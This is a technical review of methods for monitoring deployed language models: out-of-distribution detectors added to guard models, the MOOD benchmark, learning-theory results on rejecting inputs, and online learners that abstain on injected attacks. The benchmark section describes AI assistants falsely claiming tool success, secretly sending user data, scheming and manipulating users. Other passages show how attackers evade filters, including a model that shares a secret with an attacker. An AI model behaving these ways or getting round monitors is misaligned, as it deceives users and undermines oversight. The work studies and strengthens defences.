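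Exchanges are often unfamiliar or harmful without being both. For example, a request for a recipe in a language missing from the training data is only unfamiliar, and a plainly worded request for a poison is only harmful. The detector is most useful for exchanges that are both, because the guard model's verdict is least reliable on those.

### How a detector scores an input

Many detectors need only examples of ordinary, safe traffic. One kind uses perplexity. A language model trained on safe conversations assigns each token i a probability pᵢ, given the text before it, and over n tokens

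perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Text unlike the training data usually has less probable tokens and so a higher perplexity.

Another kind uses a model's activations. The developer fits a multivariate normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to the activations from safe conversations. The Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation's activations a is then

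distance = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation against the usual spread in its direction. If two independent features normally vary by about 1 and about 10, a deviation of 5 gives a distance of 5 on the first but only 0.5 on the second.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, add the two kinds of score together:

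S = S_guard + λ·S_OOD.

The weight λ determines how much unfamiliarity adds to the sum. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm, so they needed no unfamiliar examples to set it. The sum for a very unfamiliar conversation can cross the threshold even if the guard model rates the conversation harmless.

### The MOOD benchmark

Researchers can test a monitor on unfamiliar failures only if they know what was in its training data. Existing guard models were trained on vast safety datasets, which might include almost any known failure. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on narrow data and built a benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), from kinds of failure they had left out.

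The guard models were trained on 85,164 conversations. To make them, the researchers took prompts from a public dataset, had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model judge the harm. Seven test sets contain unfamiliar failures, most of them misbehaviour by the AI assistant. In one, the assistant claims that a failed or missing software tool has worked. In another, it uses tools secretly, for example to send a user's data to a third party. The other five cover jailbreaks, insecure code, scheming (where the assistant plans harm in its written reasoning), extreme flattery, and attempts to control the user. The tests also include familiar safe and unsafe conversations, and 500 safe ones machine-translated into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs.

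The table gives the share of conversations flagged by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
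| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Mean of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Harmless Swahili (false alarms) | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but their average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar sets, it rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Recall improved most on jailbreaks, the most important failure for a public monitor to catch. However, these jailbreaks came from published methods, and nobody had revised them to evade the detectors.

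Perplexity helped detect flattery, where much of the wording is unusual. It did not help detect false claims about tools, because averaging hides a few odd tokens in a long conversation, as it does with probe scores. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one, since the five nearly always agreed.

The benefit also depends on the threshold. When the threshold flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations, adding the Mahalanobis detector raised average recall across all sets, including the familiar one, from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 0.5%, it raised recall only from 33.7% to 34.9%, and the best combination reached 36.0%. Anthropic's deployed monitor flags 0.05% of traffic, a tenth of the lowest rate in these tests. The results are therefore weak evidence that such detectors would help at thresholds strict enough for refusing requests.

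Feng and colleagues found that a combined monitor built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger. A guard model trained on more varied data, without an OOD detector, did better than the combined monitor on average. When they trained it on six of the seven failure sets and tested it on the remaining one, recall averaged 52% across the seven possible test sets, compared with 39% for the combined monitor. Much of the difference came from scheming and from the two sets about tools, which resemble each other. The OOD detectors still did better on jailbreaks, with 70% recall against 61%. Recall on insecure code was below 2% with both methods.

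### Unusual but harmless, ordinary but harmful

A detector can wrongly flag many honest users. The guard model flagged none of the harmless Swahili translations, but adding the Mahalanobis detector made it flag nearly all of them. When the researchers added just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, false alarms fell to 7.6% and recall on unsafe conversations stayed the same.

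This repair takes little effort, but a developer first has to notice the false alarms and check that the conversations are harmless. They must repeat this work for each new language, file format or specialist subject. The 7.6% rate is still about 150 times the flag rate of Anthropic's system. Once Swahili counts as familiar, writing a harmful request in Swahili also no longer makes it more suspicious.

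A less aggressive method prompted an instruction-tuned language model to state how certain it was about a conversation's safety, then added that answer to the guard model's score. This raised recall on the seven unfamiliar sets only from 31.3% to 34.0%, but it flagged just 1.1% of the Swahili inputs.

If one exchange in a million is an attack, a detector that catches every attack but also flags the unusual 1% of benign exchanges has a precision of 0.01%. Unfamiliarity can justify a log entry or a second check that takes little compute, but it is a poor reason to refuse a request.

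Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Trust The Typical*. Their system, T3, learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts and treats anything sufficiently different as a potential threat. It compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours in three embedding spaces, which are numerical representations of meaning. When set to catch 95% of the offensive texts in the OffensEval collection, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing system. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer needless refusals than traditional methods on the OR-Bench benchmark.

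The OffensEval comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The offensive texts are tweets, while the safe prompts come from collections of instructions for AI assistants. A detector that could only tell tweets from instructions would score well without recognising harm.

T3 also assumes that attacks must depart from ordinary language, but the most harmful requests need not be the most unusual. The false claims about tools in MOOD are harmful but consist almost entirely of ordinary text. An attacker can also imitate ordinary traffic, for instance by putting a request in a story, as in Kramár and colleagues' tests.

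### What a batch reveals

A single input usually gives very little evidence about its source. Suppose that 50% of ordinary prompts and 51% of an attacker's prompts are longer than fifty words. The length of one prompt would barely help tell them apart. But among 100,000 prompts, about 51,000 of the attacker's would be long, compared with about 50,000 ordinary ones, a gap about six times the usual random variation. Goel and colleagues, whose abstention model takes inputs one at a time, call outlier detection from one sample "nearly impossible".

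Repetition can also reveal an attack. Someone who finds a request that the monitor misjudges can send it repeatedly. If that kind of request normally makes up one exchange in a million, a service with 100 million daily exchanges would get about 100 of them a day. A day with 10,000 would stand out, even though each request looks ordinary by itself. Counting requests this way would not detect an attacker who needs only one answer.

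T3 already uses some evidence of this kind. Two of its four measures depend on a prompt's nearest neighbours among the other prompts in the test batch, so the same prompt can get a different score in a different batch.

### Rejecting individual inputs from a batch

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, showed what a learner can guarantee when it sees the whole batch before deciding. Their model, PQ learning, takes its name from two distributions. The learner gets n labelled examples from an ordinary distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q, which can be anything at all. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it is willing to use h, and it rejects everything outside S. If f is the correct labelling rule, the two quantities to keep small are

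- false rejections: the probability that an input from P falls outside S;
- accepted errors: the probability that an input from Q falls inside S and h(x) ≠ f(x).

A PQ learner must keep their sum below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every f in a given class of rules. The definition doesn't limit rejections from Q, because rejecting all of Q may be the right response. If Q is close to P, though, the learner can't reject much of it, because the rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event).

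The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no remaining rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch.

This works because the correct rule f is one of the candidates. It agrees with h on the training examples, so if h were wrong on many of the accepted test inputs, the search would continue, because it could pick f. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

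For a class with VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, false rejections are at most ε* and accepted errors at most 2ε*. With d = 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 1%, these bounds are 3.4% and 6.8%. Lowering the false-rejection bound to 0.05% this way would take about 7.5 billion labelled examples.

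No algorithm could do much better. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, the sum of errors and rejections in PQ learning cannot shrink faster than √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. When training and test data come from the same distribution, error can shrink roughly like d/n. For d = 10 and a million examples, ignoring constants, √(d/n) is 0.3% and d/n is 0.001%.

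A second version of the theorem covers an adversary who knows the classifier and the algorithm and can replace any number of the test inputs. The learner still makes few errors on the altered batch and rejects few of the inputs the adversary left alone. This guarantee is strong, but it bounds errors only as a share of the whole batch, so when attacks are rare, a monitor could miss every one and stay far below the 6.8% limit.

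A deployer could use narrower batches where attacks might be more common, such as traffic from new accounts. But the learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples of both kinds. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, that is about 100,000 test inputs in each batch, ignoring constants.

The guarantee also requires some rule in the class to be correct on both training and test data. If the best rule has an error rate of η on each, no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates below the order of √η, so when η is 1%, the limit is roughly 10%. Rejectron is efficient only if the developer has a fast procedure for finding the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled data. That problem is NP-hard even for very simple classes.

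A method that waits for a batch cannot accept or reject the first input immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that running it daily can still be useful, with people inspecting the rejected inputs afterwards.

### Rejecting the whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by letting the learner make a cruder decision. In their model, TDS learning, the learner either rejects the entire test batch or accepts it and supplies a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

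- soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error on the test distribution is at most ε;
- completeness: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of the input features. If the test batch's moments up to degree k differ noticeably from those of the training distribution, the learner rejects the batch. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and classifies each input by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match up to a high enough degree, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training data also nearly agree on the test data.

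Klivans and colleagues obtained efficient algorithms for several classes of rules when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. One class is halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, as a linear probe does. For p features and Gaussian training inputs, their algorithm for halfspaces takes time p^(O(log(1/ε))), or time polynomial in p and 1/ε if the boundary passes through the origin.

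Other classes are much harder. For convex sets under a Gaussian distribution, ordinary learning takes roughly 2^√p time, while any TDS learner needs time exponential in p. With p = 100 features and ignoring constants, ordinary learning takes about a thousand steps and TDS learning takes about 10³⁰.

A public service can't reject a day's traffic, but it could treat a rejected batch as a warning that its measured error rates may no longer apply, and pay people to label a fresh sample. But completeness guarantees acceptance only when the distribution hasn't changed, and real traffic changes with the news and the school year, so a TDS learner could reject every day's batch and still meet the definition.

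### Why the two kinds of rejection are equivalent

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert any efficient TDS learner, which can reject a whole batch of inputs, into an efficient PQ learner, which can reject individual inputs. The result holds in the distribution-free setting, where the learner must work for every training distribution. Researchers already knew how to turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner, which looks easier because a TDS learner doesn't have to pick out the bad inputs.

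If the TDS learner accepts the batch, the PQ learner can use its classifier without rejecting any inputs. If it rejects the batch, it has distinguished m test inputs from m training inputs. Replacing the test inputs with training inputs one at a time raises the probability of acceptance by some fixed amount over the m swaps, so at least one swap must contribute at least 1/m of the rise. That swap yields a test for a single input, with a guaranteed advantage over guessing on the order of 1/m, or one in a thousand for a batch of 1,000.

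The algorithm then combines many such weak tests to divide the possible inputs into three kinds of regions. The PQ learner uses the TDS learner's classifier in regions where the TDS learner accepts. It rejects inputs in regions that contain almost only test inputs. It can give any label in regions that contain almost only training inputs, because few test inputs fall there and wrong labels add little to the test error.

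The number of layers of tests grows like m² log(1/ε), which is several million for m = 1,000 and ε = 1%. The conversion is therefore efficient in theory but impractical for a monitor. Its main use is to transfer hardness results. An efficient distribution-free TDS learner for halfspaces would also give an efficient way to learn rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or …", which researchers had long tried and failed to find. The efficient algorithms of 2023 therefore probably need assumptions about the training distribution.

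Better data offers a way around this. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces that can query the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test batch. A developer does something similar when writing borderline prompts and paying experts to label them, but no such theorem covers the rules that separate harmful from harmless language.

### Why detecting an attack is nearly as hard as classifying it

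Researchers have also tried to detect attacks one input at a time, mostly on image classifiers, which an attacker can cause to mislabel a picture by changing it slightly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting these attacks is only slightly easier than classifying the altered pictures correctly, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

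If a system labels an original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε, it can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes of up to ε/2. When the system rejects an altered image, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the system accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed because the original image is within range. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so its label is correct. The converse also holds, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

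The search can take an impractical amount of computation, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers, so a detector that implies a huge advance in classification deserves suspicion. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% under attack at a given distance, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

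The theorem doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible, and it allows for detectors that need less compute than robust classifiers. It also assumes a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and there is no agreed distance between a blunt request and the same request told as a story. For text monitors, Tramèr's result is mainly a reason to distrust high detection rates until someone has attacked the detector with full knowledge of how it works.

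### When no fast filter exists

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a stronger kind of limit. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model with a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent source. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set, much larger amount of computation to solve. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and recover a prompt's meaning, but the filter doesn't.

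The theorem concerns some models and doesn't show that any deployed model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues admit that the models it concerns may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that once seemed theoretical, which attackers used in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

The filter in the theorem receives only the prompt, not the model's internals as it runs. A probe reads those internals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, even though a probe uses very little compute. The theorem also doesn't apply to a second check about as powerful as the model, but the developer must be able to trust that check. Ball and colleagues show, under a weaker cryptographic assumption, that even filters with far more computing time fail if the model shares a secret with the attacker. That case is relevant to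 a model that works against its developer, but much less relevant to ordinary misuse.

Reading the answer as well as the prompt helps when harm is easy to recognise in the text, as in plain instructions for making a bomb. Ball and colleagues also prove that output filters can fail even when they have more computing time than the model, but only when the harm in an answer is hard to judge. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

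## Deciding when to judge an input and when to escalate it

A monitor on a live service has to handle each request as it arrives, and whether an attacker sent it is usually unknown. Goel and colleagues showed that a learner can handle such inputs if it is allowed to abstain sometimes. The learner has to detect when its own prediction might be wrong, not whether the input is an attack, and it can safely predict on an attacker's input if the answer is clear.

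### A stream with any number of injected inputs

Before the first round, an adversary fixes a distribution μ over inputs and a correct rule, which labels every input 0 (harmless) or 1 (harmful). The learner knows a class of rules that contains the correct one, but not which rule it is. In the harder version, it doesn't know μ either. Each of the T rounds has four steps.

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input.
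2. If it injects, it may choose any input at all. If it doesn't, the round is clean and the input is a random draw from μ.
3. The learner sees the input and answers 0, 1 or "abstain".
4. The learner sees the correct label.

The learner tries to keep two counts small: its mistakes on all rounds, and its abstentions on clean rounds, or clean abstentions for short.

An input is "clean" if it comes from ordinary traffic rather than an attacker. It can still be harmful, as a clumsy request for a poison would be. An attacker can also inject harmless prompts to mislead the learner but can't falsify labels, so injected inputs still come with correct ones.

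In this model, the learner isn't penalized for abstaining on an injected input. Older models penalize every abstention, so an attacker could increase the total penalty without limit. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, give content moderation as a possible use, where an abstention could trigger a cautious default policy. However, the learner can't measure its own performance. As Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, it is never told which rounds were clean, so it can count its mistakes but not its abstentions on clean rounds.

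### Why random inputs are easy and chosen inputs are hard

A class of rules shatters a set of inputs if its rules can produce every possible labeling of that set. The VC dimension of the class, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Rules that call a score harmful if it is above some cutoff have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single score, because the cutoff can lie on either side of it, but they can't shatter two scores, because no cutoff makes the lower one harmful and the higher one harmless. Rules that mark one interval of scores as harmful have VC dimension 2, and rules that compare a weighted sum of p features with a threshold, as a linear probe does, have VC dimension p + 1. On T random inputs, a good learner's mistakes grow roughly in proportion to the VC dimension d and to the logarithm of T.

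When an adversary picks every input and the learner may not abstain, a different measure applies, called the Littlestone dimension. It is defined using a binary tree with an input at each branching point, where label 0 leads left and label 1 leads right. A class of rules shatters the tree if every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters. An adversary can force a deterministic learner into one mistake per level by walking down this tree and always declaring the label that the learner did not predict. Littlestone found an algorithm that never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension.

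For cutoff rules, the midpoint attack described earlier follows such a tree and can keep halving the gap forever. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, even though the VC dimension is 1.

On a real computer, the halving has to stop. The Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, so a cutoff stored in 32 bits allows at most 32 forced mistakes. This limit is weaker for bigger classifiers, and reaches 80,000 for a linear probe with 5,000 weights of 16 bits each.

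### Why the learner should sometimes risk a mistake

The most cautious learner predicts only when every rule that fits the labels so far agrees on the new input, so it is never wrong. For cutoff rules, this is the earlier strategy of abstaining in the gap. Goel and colleagues bound its expected number of clean abstentions by 2 log T (logarithms are natural throughout), or about 28 in a million rounds. This learner doesn't need to know μ either.

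The same caution fails when the harmful scores form a single interval that may be very short. After a thousand harmless scores, the interval could still lie between any two of them, so the cautious learner abstains on every new score.

The star number of a class of rules measures this problem. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains one base rule and, for each input, another rule that disagrees with the base rule on that input but agrees on the rest. The star number is 2 for cutoff rules and infinite for intervals. A learner that is never wrong can bring the share of random inputs it abstains on toward zero for every input distribution only if the star number is finite.

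Goel and colleagues describe a better strategy for intervals, which risks a mistake to avoid abstaining on nearly everything. If a new score lies between two neighbours with the same label, the learner predicts that label, and otherwise it abstains. With one interval, it can make only one mistake, because that mistake reveals where the interval is. It then has two boundaries to locate, much like two cutoffs, and its abstentions on clean inputs grow only like log T.

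### An algorithm for known benign traffic

To extend this idea to any class with a finite VC dimension, the learner needs a measure of how much it still has to learn. Let V be the set of rules it has not yet ruled out, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh draws from μ. For instance, ρ₁ is the probability that the surviving rules disagree about a random clean input. Blanchard and colleagues combined these probabilities into one number, the weighted shattering potential:

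Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V).

The developer chooses β. For a new input x, let V₀ be the rules in V that label it 0 and V₁ the rules that label it 1. An empty set has potential zero. The learner then proceeds as follows.

1. Compute Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁).
2. If both are greater than ¾·Θ(V), abstain.
3. Otherwise, predict the label with the larger potential.
4. After a mistake, keep only the rules that give x its correct label. In all other cases, leave V unchanged.

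Each mistake shrinks the potential. The learner predicts only when the smaller of the two potentials is at most ¾·Θ(V), and a mistake means that the correct label was the one with the smaller potential. The potential therefore falls by at least a quarter. It starts no higher than (1 + β)^d and can't fall below 1, because the correct rule always survives. After M mistakes, (3/4)^M·(1 + β)^d must still be at least 1, so

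M ≤ d·log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

This limit holds on every run, not merely on average.

Clean abstentions are rare for a different reason. If V₀ and V₁ both shatter some set of k inputs, then V shatters that set together with x, because x can take either label. It follows that

Θ(V₀) + Θ(V₁) ≤ Θ(V) + E(x),

where E(x) is the sum, over k from 0 to d − 1, of β^k times the probability that V shatters x together with k fresh draws. When the learner abstains, the left side is more than 1½ times Θ(V), so E(x) must be more than half of Θ(V).

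But if x is itself a random draw, then x and the k fresh draws are simply k + 1 random draws. The average of E(x) is therefore ρ₁ + β·ρ₂ + … + β^(d−1)·ρ_d, which is at most Θ(V)/β. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this average exceeds half of Θ(V) with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds,

expected clean abstentions ≤ 2T/β.

Both bounds hold against an adaptive adversary, as long as it decides whether to inject before it sees the clean draw. Neither bound depends on how many inputs the adversary injects. With β fixed, the bound on mistakes doesn't grow with T.

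The original algorithm of Goel and colleagues tracked one shattering probability at a time, starting with ρ_d and working down. Its mistake allowance reset at each level, so its bound was d²·log T mistakes, along with 6d clean abstentions. For d = 10 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 1,380 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions. With β = T, the new bounds are 480 mistakes and 2 clean abstentions.

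### A million inputs and one cutoff

For cutoff rules, d is 1 and the potential is 1 + β·g, where g is the probability that a clean score falls in the gap where the surviving cutoffs disagree. The table lists the bounds for a million rounds.

| β | Mistakes, at most | Expected clean abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 48 | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | 64 | 0.02 |

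Multiplying β by ten raises the limit on mistakes by about eight and divides the number of abstentions on clean inputs by ten. In this model, a developer who can tolerate a few dozen mistakes can therefore avoid most false escalations by accepting a slightly higher limit.

The halving attack shows how the algorithm works. Suppose clean scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, β is 1,000, and the attacker always sends the midpoint of the gap. The potential starts at 1,001, and either label would reduce it to 501. Because 501 is less than three quarters of 1,001, the learner predicts, and the attacker makes sure the prediction is wrong.

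After ten such mistakes, the gap holds 1/1,024 of clean traffic and the potential is about 1.977. The next midpoint would leave a potential of 1.488 under either label, just above three quarters of 1.977, so the learner abstains on midpoints from then on. The attacker has caused ten mistakes instead of one per round. Few honest users notice the abstentions, because fewer than one clean score in 1,000 falls in the gap.

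For this simple class, the cautious learner may still be the better choice. It makes no mistakes and abstains on about 28 clean inputs, and most deployers would probably accept 26 extra escalations to avoid up to 48 mistakes. The potential is more useful for classes such as intervals, where the cautious learner abstains on almost everything.

### When the learner does not know the benign traffic

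The algorithm needs μ to calculate the potential. Past inputs may be a poor substitute for μ because attackers may have supplied many of them, and the learner can't identify which.

Blanchard and colleagues give an example of how an attacker could distort a learner's estimate of ρ₁. The learner might estimate ρ₁ by the share of past examples whose labels would be in doubt if it removed them one at a time. An attacker could then send a thousand copies of one example. Removing one copy leaves no doubt about its label, because the others remain, so the estimated share falls towards zero although the learner has no more information about clean traffic than before.

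The solution is to count sets of past examples instead of estimating a share, because copies can dilute a share but not a count. A set counts if, with all the other labels fixed, the class still allows every possible labelling of the set. Each such set of size k adds β^k to a new potential, with β now well below 1. The learner then uses the same three-quarters rule as before.

Each new example multiplies this potential by at most 1 + β, and each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter, so the number of mistakes can't exceed about 3.5·β·T. To limit abstentions, the proof shows that any sequence contains at most about 2d/β examples that would each make the learner abstain if it came last. Clean inputs arrive in random order, so the i-th clean input is one of these with probability at most about 2d/(β·i).

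A refinement that gives older examples more weight removes a factor of log T. The developer can then choose any α from 0 up to (but not including) 1 and get

- mistakes of order T^α;
- expected clean abstentions of order d·T^(1−α).

With d = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bounds are 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 clean abstentions at α = ½, and 100 mistakes and 10,000 clean abstentions at α = ⅓. The constants are not small, however. With β = 0.001, the version without age weights has bounds of about 3,500 mistakes and 14,500 clean abstentions.

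These results assume an oblivious adversary. They improve on those of Yu and Blanchard, who gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. Yu and Blanchard's algorithm kept both errors to about T^(3/4), or roughly 32,000 in a million rounds, before constants and factors of d.

No algorithm can do much better than the new tradeoff. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that for one class with a VC dimension of only 1, the two errors together must be of order √T. Their construction resembles a catalogue in which every topic has 1,000 subtopics and only one path from top to bottom is harmful. A million inputs arrive in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. The inputs in each block are random subtopics of one topic on the harmful path, and exactly one of that topic's subtopics is harmful. One block, picked at random, is the clean traffic,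 and the attacker has injected all the others.

Until the harmful subtopic appears in a block, a learner that predicts "harmless" is wrong on about 1 in 1,000 inputs. A learner that abstains has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the clean block, where abstentions count. Either choice adds about 1/1,000 per input to the expected number of errors and counted abstentions, so the total is of order 1,000. A learner given μ could identify the clean block and abstain in the others without adding to this total.

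Yu and Blanchard's version of this argument has explicit constants. Over a million rounds, a learner that doesn't know μ and averages fewer than two clean abstentions must average at least 7,800 mistakes against some oblivious adversary. When μ is known, the limit is 48 mistakes for about the same number of clean abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues extended the lower bound to every VC dimension, and it matches their algorithm's guarantee up to constants.

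Knowing what benign traffic looks like can help a lot, but how much depends on the class of rules. For cutoff rules, the cautious learner does well without that knowledge.

### Learning what benign traffic looks like

No developer knows the distribution of benign traffic exactly, and naively estimating it well enough for the theorem looks impractical. The algorithm of Goel and colleagues uses shattering probabilities as small as T^(−d), and Edelman and Goel note that a naive estimate of the quantities it needs would take T^O(d) samples. For d = 10 and T = one million rounds, T^d is 10⁶⁰.

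Yu and Blanchard found that a much smaller bank of inputs known to be clean can replace full knowledge of μ. With this bank, their learner makes fewer than 5d²·log(1/ε) mistakes and at most 18·ε·T expected abstentions on clean inputs over T rounds. For d = 1, ε = 0.001 and a million rounds, these bounds allow at most 34 mistakes and 18,000 expected abstentions on clean inputs, or 1.8% of rounds. The theorem would require a bank of about 330 million inputs, more than three days of traffic for a service with 100 million exchanges a day.

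The later method of Blanchard and colleagues needs less. It divides the bank into blocks of N inputs and abstains on clean inputs at a rate of roughly 8d/N. For d = 1, blocks of 8,000 would bring that rate down to about 0.1%. The number of blocks depends on the class and on an unspecified constant.

A real deployer might be able to collect a nearly clean bank of exchanges because attacks are rare. If one exchange in a million is an attack, a random sample of 8,000 has less than a 1% chance of containing any. An attacker who floods the service with prompts would raise that chance, so sampling a few exchanges from each of many established accounts would be safer.

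The limit on mistakes also holds when the developer's estimate of benign traffic is wrong, because the proof works for any distribution that the developer uses in the potential. Only the limit on clean abstentions requires the right distribution. If the assumed and true distributions differ by 1% in total variation, the learner may abstain on up to an additional 1% of the clean inputs, or 10,000 in a million. The same applies if benign traffic changes after the developer makes an accurate estimate. For example, a new school term would cause a monitor of this kind to escalate some inputs needlessly, but the monitor would not exceed its limit on mistakes.

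### Attackers who adapt

When the learner knows μ, its guarantees hold against adaptive attackers too. The proof for unknown μ rearranges the clean inputs while keeping the injected ones fixed, which is valid if the attacker chose every injected input in advance. An adaptive attacker's inputs depend on earlier clean inputs and on the learner's answers, so rearranging the clean inputs would change the attack. Nobody yet knows whether a learner that doesn't know μ can keep both errors to a vanishing share of rounds against an adaptive attacker for every class with finite VC dimension.

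Yu and Blanchard did this for some classes, including linear classifiers. These classes have a finite reduction dimension, which means that fixing a limited number of labels can leave only a limited number of different sets of consistent rules, as judged by how the rules label any sample. Since the learner can't tell which past inputs are clean, it creates one expert for every possible bank of them. At least one expert has a bank with only clean inputs, and the learner tries to do nearly as well as that expert without knowing which it is.

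Blanchard and colleagues combine the experts by giving each a weight. The learner abstains if only a small share of the total weight supports either label. Otherwise, it predicts the label with less weight against it. After a prediction, it halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. After an abstention, it raises the weight of the experts that were willing to predict.

For linear classifiers with p features, this gives mistakes of order T^α + p⁵·log⁵T and clean abstentions of order p⁵·T^(1−α)·log⁵T. These bounds grow with T at the right rate for an extremely long run, but they are of little use for any real service. With ten features, and ignoring constants, p⁵·log⁵T exceeds T, the total number of inputs, until T reaches almost two trillion. A service with 100 million exchanges a day would take about 50 years to receive that many.

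Edelman and Goel have a better result for linear classifiers with two features. Their learner makes a prediction if a wrong answer would remove enough of the remaining uncertainty, which it measures using small sets of earlier examples. Over T rounds, the two kinds of error together are of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### How well the assumptions fit a monitor

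All these theorems except Heinzler's on noise require the class to contain a rule that is right about every input. A class of cutoffs on a probe's score can't meet this condition. A chemistry teacher's harmless question might score 0.9 and an attack written as a story 0.3, and no cutoff classifies both correctly. Once the learner has seen both labels, it has ruled out every cutoff, and the guarantee no longer applies.

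A richer class is more likely to contain a correct rule, but it has a higher VC dimension. For a linear probe with 5,000 features, the bound with β = 1,000,000 is about 240,000 mistakes in a million rounds. That is worse than the limit of 80,000 that follows from finite precision for a learner that never abstains. The theorem is therefore of little use for probes of this size, and the bound would be even weaker for a large language model acting as the monitor.

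Wrong labels are dangerous because the learner discards every rule that contradicts a label. If reviewers mislabelled 1% of a million inputs at random, the first of those 10,000 wrong labels would eliminate the correct rule for good.

Heinzler studied a learner that waits until it has a batch of labels, then discards only the rules that make clearly more errors on the batch than the best rule does. If it discards rules too readily, it may lose the correct one and start making mistakes, but if it discards them too slowly, the remaining rules keep disagreeing and it abstains too often. Heinzler's error bounds cover only cutoff rules, a known distribution, and labels that flip at random with a fixed probability, so they don't apply to an attacker who chooses which labels to falsify.

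Letting a monitor abstain on attacks without penalty is more realistic than it sounds, at least for some monitors. Blanchard and colleagues motivate it with a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and starts work early. If it doesn't predict, it waits until the branch is known, as a processor without this feature always would. A deployer who could afford to run the second check on all traffic is in much the same position. On the earlier estimate for Anthropic's system, checking all traffic this way would add about 12% to the cost of serving the model, so escalating every attack would be affordable.

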